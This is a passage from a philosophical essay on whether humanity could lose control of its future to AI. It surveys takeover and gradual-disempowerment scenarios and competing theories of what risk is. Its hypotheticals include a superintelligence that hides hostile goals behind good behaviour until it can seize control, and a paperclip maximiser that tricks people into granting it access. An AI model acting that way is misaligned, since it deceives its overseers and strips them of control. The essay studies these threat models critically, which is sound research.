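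People have had a more modest kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the explicit influence people exert when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike from the implicit influence they have because they are needed. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders. Societies have treated their members abominably, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This limits how badly institutions can serve people, without anybody having to enforce the limit.

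Humanity could also lose control that it does not yet have. If a trustee steals a ten-year-old's inheritance, she loses the control she would have had over it as an adult, even though she has never managed it. People may eventually learn to make decisions together about their long-term future, and a permanent takeover would end that possibility as well as the clumsy influence they have now. This loss is harder to assess than the loss of being needed because it depends on how likely people were to learn to make such decisions.

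### Sudden takeover and cumulative collapse

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe from AI, which she calls decisive and accumulative. On the decisive route, a single superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment popularised by Bostrom in which a superintelligence is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which is useful for almost any goal, and uses it to make better plans for acquiring everything else. Because modern economies, power grids and communications are closely connected, it can extend its reach from one to the next. When people resist, it acts on social and political networks as well. Each gain makes the next one easier and outside intervention harder. Nothing slows its growth in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number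 of predators, and it eventually turns the world's resources, including people, into paperclips.

This story depends mostly on nothing slowing or stopping the superintelligence. Kasirzadeh describes this as an assumption of the decisive hypothesis, so a critic can accept that the steps follow from one another and still doubt that a real superintelligence would meet so little resistance. Arguments that a takeover is unavoidable are meant to answer this doubt. One could raise the doubt about the safety report's third condition, because a system without access to factories, money or the internet cannot start by acquiring them unless it first persuades or tricks someone into giving it access.

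On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock brings it down. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, criminals hack household devices, and governments watch everybody, so citizens trust neither the news nor the state. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer believe official information do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. Failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

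Humanity loses control of its future in this scenario even though no machine takes over. Survivors might govern their own villages as they pleased, but they would lack the means to shape anything larger.

The claim that society could not recover needs the most support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a crisis could be permanent. A connected world can also send help to the places that need it, unless the shock hits all of them together, which is presumably why the cyberattack in her scenario strikes three continents at once.

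### Losing control while everything works

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow route that need not involve a collapse. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures shape our collective future, and at present they give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
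3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually they may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

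In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Firms serve people because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labour. If AI does the work, by default that money will no longer go to them. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this could make the political problem worse. States that rely on taxpayers have reason to listen to them, whereas "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenue, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived off AI profits would be in the same position, except that its citizens would also depend on it for their income.

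Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

Humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system disobeying anyone. Every company could be able to switch off its AI, but a company that did so alone might go bankrupt. People would then control each system but not the whole, much as drivers in a traffic jam control their own cars but not the jam. The 2026 safety report calls such cases *passive* loss of control and mentions them in a footnote, because its chapter on loss of control deals with AI systems that actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds,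 as the 2025 edition did.

Jedlička objects that both slow scenarios show a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes things worse, but none that would slow the decline. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise, possibly before the harm arrives. The mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke serious conflict, just as a rumour can cause a run on a solvent bank.

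This criticism is fairer to Kasirzadeh than to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that an AI-equipped state might predict and suppress protests. They also say intervention is still possible, though nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since a general strike is powerful only while the economy needs workers. If people object early, Jedlička is probably right that the future will branch in ways these scenarios leave out. If early AI makes most people richer, as it may in relative disempowerment, they could easily wait until their objections can be ignored without much harm to anyone.

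### Four outcomes

The table compares four ways things could turn out.

| Outcome | Do humans lose control? | Does the future lose value? | Can humans reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes, nearly all the value that depends on humanity | No |
| Survival without power | Yes | Probably a great deal, depending on how the systems in charge treat people | Perhaps, if those systems break down or come to need people again |
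| A good life under a benevolent AI that nobody can remove | Yes | Little, unless self-government is very valuable in itself | No, unless the AI chooses to step down |
| Shared control | In part | Perhaps not at all | Only where humans can act without the AI's consent |

If humans share control with a superintelligence, how much control they keep depends partly on the terms. Suppose that both must agree to every major decision. Humans can then block anything new, but if they once agreed to let the AI run the power grid, they cannot take it back without the AI's consent. Requiring both sides to agree preserves existing arrangements, including bad ones. Humans would be better placed if every such agreement lapsed after ten years unless both sides renewed it, provided that the AI actually handed the grid back.

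In the third row, humanity loses control without an existential catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but predicts that the resulting futures will be less than ideal. They might still be better than what people could expect if they kept control. If people left to themselves had an even chance of ruining a future worth 100, its expected value would be 50, so a benevolent AI that took over and guaranteed them 90 would improve their prospects.

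An existential catastrophe could also happen without humans losing control of AI. Governments might keep their AI systems perfectly obedient and order them to fight a war that killed everyone.

### Whether control matters for its own sake

Kulveit and colleagues support both sides of this question. They write that losing the ability to direct the economy's resources towards our chosen ends would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life did not fall. But they call a culture produced mostly by AI "not obviously bad in and of itself", and worry that people would be less able to keep harmful ideologies and addictive content in check.

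The second remark treats control as insurance. People need it because they might have misjudged the AI, or the AI might change, and without control they could not correct either problem. On this view, control would have no value if we could be certain that the AI was good and would remain so. We will never be certain of that, so someone who values control only as insurance can still object strongly to giving it up.

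Someone who values control for its own sake thinks that something would be missing even if the future were certain to go well. Consider a woman of forty whose parents choose her job, her home and her husband, and always choose better than she would have. Many people would not want her life, however well it went. But her situation is less like life under a benevolent AI than it seems. The safety report describes individual autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values that are one's own and the freedom to act on them. A benevolent AI could leave every person that freedom in private life and decide only the large questions, such as whether to settle other planets. Nearly everybody already has negligible influence over questions of that size, and few of us feel deprived by this.

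A defender of control can answer that a people may value governing itself even though no single member's vote makes a difference. Colonies have demanded independence without showing that they would be better governed. But they usually also had good reason to distrust their rulers, so their example does not show that they valued self-government for its own sake. The imaginary case has the same problem, since it is hard to picture an all-powerful machine and really believe that nothing will go wrong.

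Even if human control matters for its own sake, losing it isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. If self-government accounts for a tenth of what makes a future good, losing it would be serious but well short of any proposed threshold for such a catastrophe.

### Who counts as humanity

So far "humanity" has meant the people we know and their descendants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (*Philosophy of AI*), Sauchelli argues that what counts as an existential risk to us depends on what we are. He compares two answers from personal ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what kind of thing a person is. According to *animalism*, each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, while according to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your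 memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. That intuition favours the psychological approach.

The two theories differ on whether humanity would survive merging with machines. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with non-biological parts, until little but the upper brain or nervous system remains. An animalist would say that the original organisms no longer exist, so humanity has gone extinct even if every operation succeeded. On the psychological approach, the same people are still there. If they then uploaded their minds to a computer, they would all die if minds like ours need living tissue, but might survive if a mind can run on any suitable hardware, a view philosophers associate with functionalism.

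Animalists could widen their definition to include species properly related to ours, so that ordinary evolution would not count as extinction. Sauchelli thinks it is an open question whether such a flexible category can define what we essentially are. The psychological approach also has a strange consequence, because if continuous memory is essential to us, an event that wiped everyone's memory might end humanity without killing any human organism.

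In replacement, unlike in merger, the AI systems that outlive us were never any of the people who died. For an animalist, replacement by non-biological AI is always extinction. A functionalist may count AI systems with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity as some of us, perhaps as "our exceptionally gifted brethren". Sauchelli describes a case in which such systems try to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and fail. If they are some of us, humanity survives in them, which a functionalist may consider better than a world with nobody in it. Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, are any of us, because he is not convinced that a digital system can have the relevant kind of consciousness.

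It could also be a mistake to define humanity by what we are. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from what we value, and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, since it may matter to us that human bodies carry on. Sauchelli replies that she would need to explain why that physical kinship *should* matter. People who care about their grandchildren may not think this care needs to be justified.

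Counting AI systems as part of humanity affects whether humanity has gone extinct more than whether it has lost control. If conscious machines count as human and are the only survivors, humanity still exists and still governs itself. But if *Homo sapiens* survive under machines they cannot remove, calling the machines human only means that some humans permanently rule all the others. Most people who fear losing control to AI would also fear such a dictatorship.

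## Whether risk is a probability or a feature of the world

People can agree on what losing control would be and still disagree about what a risk of it is. The usual answer is that losing control has some probability of happening. Some philosophers and risk researchers hold instead that a risk is something in the world, such as a hidden defect or a disaster that could easily happen.

### A nonzero probability

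Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument for existential risk against Müller and Cannon. They had objected that a superintelligence would be better than us at ethical reasoning, so it would see that turning the world into paperclips is wrong and choose another goal. Häggström gives the usual reply that a machine needs some standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. Switching goals usually wouldn't lead to more paperclips, so a machine built to make them would usually keep its goal. But he admits that this reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them acts on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

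He doesn't think he has to refute it, because he takes the conclusion of the argument to be about probability: "a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong". Suppose someone thinks that a catastrophe has a probability of 20% if the Tall Order is false and 0% if it is true. If she gives the Tall Order an even chance, her overall figure is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%. Her doubt has halved the risk, but she could remove it only by becoming certain. (Even the Tall Order might not save us. Häggström mentions Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure is the only objective good, a superintelligence would have moral reasons to replace human brains with matter that feels more of it.)

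This defence would also make a new brand of toothpaste an existential risk, since nobody can be absolutely certain that it won't set off a disastrous chain of events. We want to know how large the probability is. Häggström stresses that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and he puts his own credence in an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%. But he bases that figure on arguments he makes elsewhere, and it doesn't follow from his point about uncertainty.

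His definition also leaves open what makes it true that there is a risk. If the Tall Order is true and it is morally better to keep us alive, no superintelligence would turn us into paperclips. On his reading there is still a risk today, because we don't know whether the Tall Order is true. The risk is partly our ignorance, and it would shrink if philosophers settled a question about morality, even if nobody changed the machines.

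### A danger nobody has noticed

Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, based his account of risk on realism, the view that what exists does not depend on what we believe about it. A realist about risk would say that people in a village below a cracked dam are already at risk, even if nobody has seen the crack.

Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, examined definitions of this kind, such as risk as a situation or event in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. They thought such definitions gave research a sound foundation but clashed with everyday usage. If a risk is just a state of the world, they argued, we can't call it high or low, or compare two options by how risky they are. They instead proposed defining risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an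 activity for something humans value. In *The logical status of risk* (2010), Rosa reaffirmed that a risk is a state of the world, "independent of percipient actors". He also argued that a definition that combines what a risk is with how we know about it contradicts itself.

A realist can rank risks, provided they say which feature of the world they are ranking. Aven and Renn are right that "something is at stake" doesn't come in degrees in the way ranking requires, but some states of the world do. One crack in a dam can be wider than another, and if there are objective chances, the chance that the dam bursts this winter is a fact about the dam that an engineer could compare with other chances.

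Two later papers reject both positions. Merkelsen (2011), in *The constitutive element of probabilistic agency in risk*, argues that Rosa wrongly treats "risk" and "danger" as synonyms, and that Aven and Renn separate the concept of risk from its practical use in a way that ordinary language doesn't allow. He concludes that risks are real only within a "subjective ontology". Solberg and Njå (2012), in *Reflections on the ontological status of risk*, go further, denying that risk exists in any ontological sense. In their view, only possible future states of affairs exist, which people may or may not interpret as involving risk, so all claims about risk are subjective.

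"Subjective" seems too strong here. In the raffle, Anna's evidence supported a 10% probability of winning, however lucky she felt. A risk could similarly depend on a body of evidence without depending on anyone's opinion. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) take this position in *Varieties of Risk*, where they hold that a judgement about risk always involves some evidence, usually the speaker's own. But the villagers below the dam then run no great risk relative to what they know, and Rosa wanted to say that they do.

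The dispute continues. Ylönen and Aven (2023), in *A framework for understanding risk*, still sought to reconcile sociological and risk-scientific views of what risk is and how we know about it. For superintelligence, the dispute matters most if everyone is wrongly confident that a system is safe. A realist can say the system was dangerous all along, but someone who defines risk by uncertainty can say so only if they mean the uncertainty people should have had.

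### Risk as a disposition

Grenier and Barton (2021), in *Une ontologie dispositionnelle du risque*, try to accommodate both sides. They wanted a definition that software could use to organise and exchange medical data, and they propose that a risk is a disposition whose realisation is undesirable for some agent. A disposition is a property that a thing can have without showing it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if dropped, and its fragility is realised when it breaks.

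On this account, the disposition exists whether or not anyone knows about it, but it counts as a risk only relative to someone's preferences. The fragility of a glass is a risk for its owner, though not for an artist who wants broken glass for a mosaic. Likewise, two people could agree that an AI is disposed to take control from humans, but only one might call this a risk, because the other would welcome it. Müller and Cannon make a similar argument against people who don't believe in objective morality. They say that such people can call AI a risk only in their own ethics, and can't discuss with anyone else whose ethics is better. Häggström, who is skeptical about objective morality himself but discusses ethics almost daily, calls this a straw man.

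A realist can treat risk as a disposition, which is a feature of the world and comes in degrees, since some glasses break at a lighter knock than others. But a glass's risk of breaking also depends on its surroundings. A wine glass is just as fragile in a padded crate as at the edge of a table, yet its owner has more reason to worry when it is on the table. A defender could ascribe the disposition to the whole situation, including the glass, the table and anything that might knock the glass off. That disposition would be stronger at the edge of the table, but it is then hard to say how it differs from an objective chance that the glass will break.

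### Two bombs with the same odds

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks risk depends on how easily the harm could happen. He argued for this in 2015 with two cases, which Ebert and colleagues describe. In each, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area and nobody can find it in time.

Pritchard imagines two bombs and stipulates that the odds against each exploding are fourteen million to one. The *lottery bomb* explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw. The *far-fetched bomb* explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly far riskier, because only a few coloured balls would have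 to fall differently for it to explode, whereas a great deal would have to change for the far-fetched bomb to explode.

Pritchard makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Philosophers rank them by how similar they are to the actual world, and call the most similar ones "close". His *modal* account defines the risk of a harm without using probability, as the closeness of the closest world in which the harm happens.

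Ebert and colleagues doubt that the bomb cases support this view. When they put the cases to 105 people, the most common preference was for the far-fetched bomb, but a majority judged the two risks equal, and only about one in three thought the lottery bomb riskier. People may also not have believed the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to one for a similar ten-goal victory. If all three conditions are that unlikely and independent, the odds against the far-fetched bomb are about 125 billion to one, and someone who cares only about probability should prefer it.

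In *A unified theory of risk*, Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) defend the intuition. They argue that mental shortcuts usually mislead people who lack the relevant facts, whereas here people know the odds are equal and still feel a difference. But this assumes that people accept the odds they have read, and the bookmaker's figure casts doubt on that.

The modal account has a more serious problem, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world. Suppose someone is about to drill into a wall in a house from the 1970s and wonders whether the wall contains asbestos. If it does, the closest world with asbestos in the wall is the actual one, so the risk is as high as it can be. She can judge the risk to be low only if she judges that there is no asbestos, and if she could judge that, she wouldn't need to think about risk.

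Pritchard answers that the actual risk is one thing and a reasonable assessment of it another, and that people are often wrong about objective facts. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, report a rejoinder by Martin Smith that seems to me*—*

as it does to them*—*to succeed. Even a reasonable assessment of the risk as low requires being in a position to judge reasonably that the wall contains no asbestos. O'Sullivan and Mace still find a use for the modal account. If an asteroid that nobody knows about is heading for the Earth, there is a sense in which the risk of a collision is high, although nobody has any evidence of it.

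### What would call for an explanation

Ebert and colleagues propose a different account, which they call *normic*. It makes the risk of a harm depend on how normal the harm would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in their sense if it requires special explanation, regardless of how often it happens. A car's failure to start when its owner turns the key is abnormal because there must be some explanation, such as a flat battery. But a lottery draw of six particular numbers needs no special explanation, however unlikely it was, because some six numbers had to come up. The lottery bomb is therefore riskier than the far-fetched one, as Pritchard thought. But abnormal things do happen, so a person can judge that the risk of asbestos is low without first deciding whether any is present.

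A third bomb is a problem for both the modal and normic accounts. It explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, and the odds against this are roughly a billion to one. Its numbers could come up as easily as those of the original lottery bomb, and would need as little explanation, so both accounts rank the two bombs as equally risky, even though the third is about seventy times less likely to explode. Ebert and colleagues conclude that there is more than one legitimate notion of risk, and they keep the probabilistic and normic ones.

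O'Sullivan and Mace try to work out which notion suits which decision. They recommend the normic notion for someone with no symptoms who is deciding whether to run a marathon. Her death from cardiac arrest would call for an explanation, so the risk is low, and she can see this without statistics. A city council deciding whether to hold the marathon should use probabilities. If one runner in 100,000 dies and 10,000 take part, the probability of a death is about 10%, although each death would be abnormal.

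Their division doesn't seem right for single decisions. A woman choosing which lottery bomb to put under her own chair would be making one decision for herself, and she would be foolish not to choose the one with odds of a billion to one against it exploding. Normality is useful to the runner mainly because she lacks good statistics.

Hirvelä and Paterson also object that, on the normic account, the risk of an event can be low even when you know it will happen. If you bend a stick of dry spaghetti from both ends until it snaps, it breaks into three or more pieces, which reputedly puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. After breaking enough sticks, you know the next one will do the same. But the result still calls for an explanation, so its risk is low on the normic account.

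### Counting worlds and weighing them

Hirvelä and Paterson think both accounts are partly right, because a harm is riskier if it happens in more of the possible worlds and also if it happens in closer ones. Their *unified theory* combines the two by weighting each world by its similarity to the actual world. Their example has five worlds, with similarities of 1 (the actual world), 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 3, so dividing each by 3 gives weights that add up to 1. The risk of a harm is then the total weight of the worlds in which it happens.

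If the harm happens in the two worlds with similarity 0.7, its risk is 1.4/3, or about 47%. If it happens in the worlds with similarities 0.5 and 0.1, its risk is 0.6/3, or 20%, even though it also happens in two of the five worlds. If it happens only in the actual world, its risk is a third, so a harm can actually happen without having the maximum risk. The theory also ranks the three bombs in the intuitive order, as long as none of them actually explodes.

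Hirvelä and Paterson accept that the far-fetched bomb is the riskier one if its conditions are in fact going to be met. The person with the drill therefore still can't work out her risk without knowing what is in the wall. She could calculate her risk with asbestos and her risk without it, then average the two, but she would need a probability of asbestos to do it.

### A powerful AI that has behaved well

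Suppose two rival companies have each put a superintelligence in charge of power grids, banks and weapons factories. Nobody knows either system's goals, either could permanently take control from humans if it tried, and they have identical records of good behavior over two years. But one is waiting for the right moment and will then take over, while the other is harmless and never will.

On the probabilistic account, both systems carry the same risk, because people have the same evidence about both. The level of risk depends on how strongly good behaviour indicates that a system is harmless. Suppose that, before the two years began, the probability that such a system would eventually try to take over was 20%. If 90% of dangerous systems and all harmless ones would have behaved well for this long, the probability is now 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. If only 10% of dangerous systems would have behaved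 well, it is 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. So we would need to know how often dangerous systems behave well for two years, which we cannot learn from the record itself.

On the dispositional account, the two systems differ because the patient one is disposed to take over and the harmless one isn't, just as one of two glasses may be fragile even if nobody has dropped either. To tell them apart, people would have to understand the systems' inner workings or see what each does when it believes it could take over.

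On the modal account, the patient system carries the greatest possible risk because it will actually take over. The harmless one is harder to judge. A takeover can be remote even when a single decision by the machine would be enough. The Queen needed only to open her mouth and speak Polish, yet Pritchard counts this as far-fetched because it would have been so unlike her. A takeover by the harmless system is just as remote, despite its power, if its good conduct is as settled as the Queen's habits, but close if a slightly different training run would have given it hostile goals. Nobody can tell which is the case without knowing the system's goals and how they came about.

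The normic account again treats the systems alike, but it could rate the risk as low or high. Someone who takes good behaviour as a sign of good goals will think a takeover would need a special explanation, so she will judge the risk low. Someone who expects almost any superintelligence to seek power, and to wait until it can win, will think a takeover would need no special explanation, so she will judge the risk high. This second person can also think continued good behaviour would need no special explanation. A high normic risk is compatible with the harm being improbable.

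| Account | Patient system | Harmless system | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Same as the harmless one | Same as the patient one | How often such systems are dangerous, and how often dangerous ones behave well |
| Dispositional | A risk | No risk | Inner workings, or behaviour when a takeover seems possible |
| Modal | Maximal | Depends on how little would have to change | Actual goals, and how easily they could have been different |
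| Normic | Same as the harmless one | Same as the patient one | What would explain the good behaviour, and what would explain a takeover |
| Unified | High, but not maximal | Lower, if takeovers are rare or remote | Actual goals, and how many worlds contain a takeover and how close they are |

On the normic account, the kind of evidence also matters. Hirvelä and Paterson discuss two legal cases in which a bus injures a pedestrian. In one, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses on that street. In the other, the companies have equal shares of the traffic, and a witness who is 75% reliable identifies a Blue Bus. Many people would hold the company liable only in the second case, though the probability is the same in both. A mistake by the witness would need an explanation, but no explanation is needed if the bus happened to be one of the 25% that Blue Bus doesn't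 own.

We could have the same two kinds of evidence about an AI. We may know only that 95% of systems trained the way it was are harmless. Or we may know that half of them are harmless and that an inspection that is right 95% of the time has cleared this one. The probability that it is dangerous is 5% either way, but the normic risk is low only in the second case. A court may have good reasons not to blame a company on statistics alone. Those reasons don't apply to someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence, because she isn't blaming anyone and the probability of disaster is 5% in both cases.

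### Whether risks can add up

On the modal and normic accounts, the risk that at least one of several harms happens is no greater than the risk of the riskiest one. The closest world in which A or B happens is either the closest world with A or the closest with B, and the same is true of the most normal world. Ebert and colleagues count this as an advantage because people often reason this way. If a breakdown and a traffic jam are both low risks and nothing else could make you late, it is natural to conclude that being late is a low risk. Courts do something similar when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt of each element of a crime separately, as do regulators who ignore every hazard below some threshold.

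Hirvelä and Paterson reply with an example of two bets on a fair die. Jani loses his bet if the die shows a six, and Leinonen loses his if it shows a five or a six. Leinonen clearly runs the greater risk, but the modal and normic accounts imply that the two risks are equal. Hirvelä and Paterson add that regulators can still ignore small hazards to save effort, without pretending that small hazards never accumulate.

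Humans could lose control in many ways, so small risks can add up to a large one. If there are twenty independent routes to a takeover and each has a probability of 3%, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Someone who judged each route to be low risk and stopped there would greatly underestimate the total risk. Risk also accumulates when companies release one fairly safe system after another.

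The modal and normic accounts can rank risks, but they can't show how much greater one is than another. Hirvelä and Paterson point out that this makes them hard to use for weighing a larger risk of one thing against a smaller risk of something worse. Deciding whether the benefits of a superintelligence justify the danger takes more than a ranking. The dispositional account doesn't supply a scale by itself, because no one knows how to combine the strengths of different dispositions to seize power numerically. The unified theory does better, since its risks can be added and the differences between them are exact.

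### Whether likelihood comes back in

Closeness and normality are different from probability. However many tickets a lottery has, each could win as easily as any other, and its win would need no explanation. The spaghetti example shows that even an event we are sure of can need an explanation. Greaves argued that we can only separate live possibilities from bare ones by how probable they are, but these examples suggest that we can also do so by how easily they could come about.

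In these examples, it would also be unwise to act on anything but the probability. So the non-probabilistic accounts are different from probability, but where they differ, they are mostly worse guides to action. They do better as descriptions of what we fear. "This system is disposed to deceive us" and "we came close to disaster" may both be true and important without being claims about how likely anything was.

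Looking for evidence that a possibility is close tends to reintroduce likelihood. To find out whether hostile goals were a close possibility for the harmless system, engineers might repeat its training with small changes and measure how frequently such goals appear. They could insist that this frequency is only a sign of closeness and not the same thing, but they would have little other evidence.

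The risks in Hirvelä and Paterson's theory obey the standard axioms of probability, but they say the theory is fundamentally modal because it also requires closer worlds to get more weight, and closeness is not itself a matter of probability. The theory could equally be described as a rule for choosing probabilities before the evidence comes in, and they describe one way of seeing the difference in those terms. Under either description, someone has to specify how similar the worlds are. Hirvelä and Paterson can stipulate this for five imaginary worlds, but nobody has a comparable way to determine how similar our world is to one in which a superintelligence takes over.

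## Catastrophe as fate, duty and a change in human existence

Probability, disposition, closeness and normality are ways of describing a catastrophe that may or may not happen. Some philosophers approach catastrophe differently. Hans Jonas argued that humanity has a duty to go on existing. Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders thought that technology damages people before any disaster happens. Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposes that we treat the catastrophe as already part of the future, so that we will act to avoid it.

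None of the four built these arguments around AI, and it is mostly others who have applied them to superintelligence. Jonas's examples come from ecology and biomedicine, Heidegger's from heavy industry, and Anders wrote about machines and the atomic bomb. Dupuy's *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* is mainly concerned with the climate, though it cites the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species.

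### The duty that there be people

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that older systems of ethics could take humanity's existence for granted. Maxims such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself" govern how people treat those around them, and humanity would survive however people treated each other. Modern technology has effects that are large, cumulative and often irreversible, so people can now cause human extinction.

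Jonas thought that Kant's ethics could not forbid people from enjoying themselves now and letting humanity end afterwards. Kant told us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow, and Jonas saw no contradiction in willing both the enjoyment and the end. He therefore proposed a further imperative, addressed to governments more than to individuals, to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

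Jonas held that humanity has this duty to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness, because there can be no obligations without beings capable of having them. Someone who goes by expected value would instead have to say that extinction is no loss if the future is likely to be slightly worse than nothing.

The word "genuine" adds a condition that people could fail to meet without dying out. Jonas worried that drugs and brain implants that control behaviour would turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems". People who lived happily under a benevolent superintelligence might also fail to meet the condition if they no longer decided anything that mattered.

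The argument has a gap, because it doesn't follow from the fact that obligations require people that there ought to be people. Similarly, there would be no duty to repay loans if there were no loans, but that is no reason to borrow. Jonas saw this difficulty and wrote that the duty to ensure that there are people could rest only on metaphysics. He then wrote that "here is where I get stuck", because modern science had eroded the foundations from which such norms could be derived.

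A duty to preserve humanity is of little use unless we know which actions endanger it. Jonas argued that our power to act now exceeds our power to foresee, and that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that the bad prognosis should take precedence over the good one. Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility* summarises this as a rule that the worst case should count for more than the hoped-for benefits when a technology could do irreparable harm.

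Jonas called this approach the "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, explains that for Jonas we recognise what matters when we perceive that it is at stake. This seems right, but it limits what we can learn from fear. A mother who imagines losing her son learns how much he means to her, but not how likely he is to die.

The rule also works only when just one choice is dangerous. If Good was right that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then refusing to build one also has a terrible prognosis, and people cannot use the rule to decide without comparing the two prognoses, presumably by judging how likely each is.

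### What technology does before any disaster

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger (1954) wrote that the actual threat from technology "has already affected man in his essence". He meant that technology changes how things appear to people, and eventually how people appear to themselves. He considered this, rather than lethal machines, the main threat.

Heidegger called things that people encounter as resources held ready for use "standing-reserve". He called the demand to see everything in this way *Gestell*, which his translators render as "Enframing". His best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge crosses the river without changing what it is, but a hydroelectric plant makes it a supplier of water pressure. Even the tourists who come to admire the view see something that the holiday industry has ordered up for them. Likewise, coal in a stockpile is heat stored for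 later use, and an airliner on the runway is there only to be ready for take-off.

The demand extends to people. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for a timber industry that supplies paper to newspapers, which shape public opinion. Heidegger pointed out that people already talked about "human resources".

Heidegger thought that people could come to see themselves as mere stock while believing that they were masters of the Earth, and that they could lose every other way of seeing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that he defined humanity by its ability to see the world in different ways, so people who lost that ability would have lost what makes them human. This claim is ontological in the sense that it concerns a way of being human, and it could come true even if nobody died and every machine worked.

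If Heidegger is right, keeping control of AI would not remove the danger. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) says that people are "being ordered forth" to serve technology, which only seems to be a means in their hands. Engineers who made a superintelligence perfectly obedient would solve the problem that worries most AI safety researchers, but they might make Heidegger's problem worse, because people would then have an even more powerful means of putting everything to use.

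He wrote that this way of seeing is never "a fate that compels", and he hoped that art might keep another one alive. His view is therefore quite different from the claim that an AI takeover is certain.

Heidegger asserts that the technological way of seeing drives out all the others, but he doesn't show it. A hospital manager can think of a patient as an occupied bed and, an hour later, sit with him and see a frightened old man. A forester may love the trees he measures for the mill. Heidegger may be describing a habit that people can have alongside others. If so, it is a serious fault in modern life but not a loss of anyone's essence.

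Anders, who studied with Jonas at Marburg, described a "Promethean shame" that people feel when they compare themselves with the high quality of the things they have made, because people are born rather than designed. This fits AI better than it fitted the machines of the 1950s. A doctor who is embarrassed by how her judgement compares with a machine's may stop using her own, and if enough people did the same, humans would have given up much of their control before any machine tried to take it.

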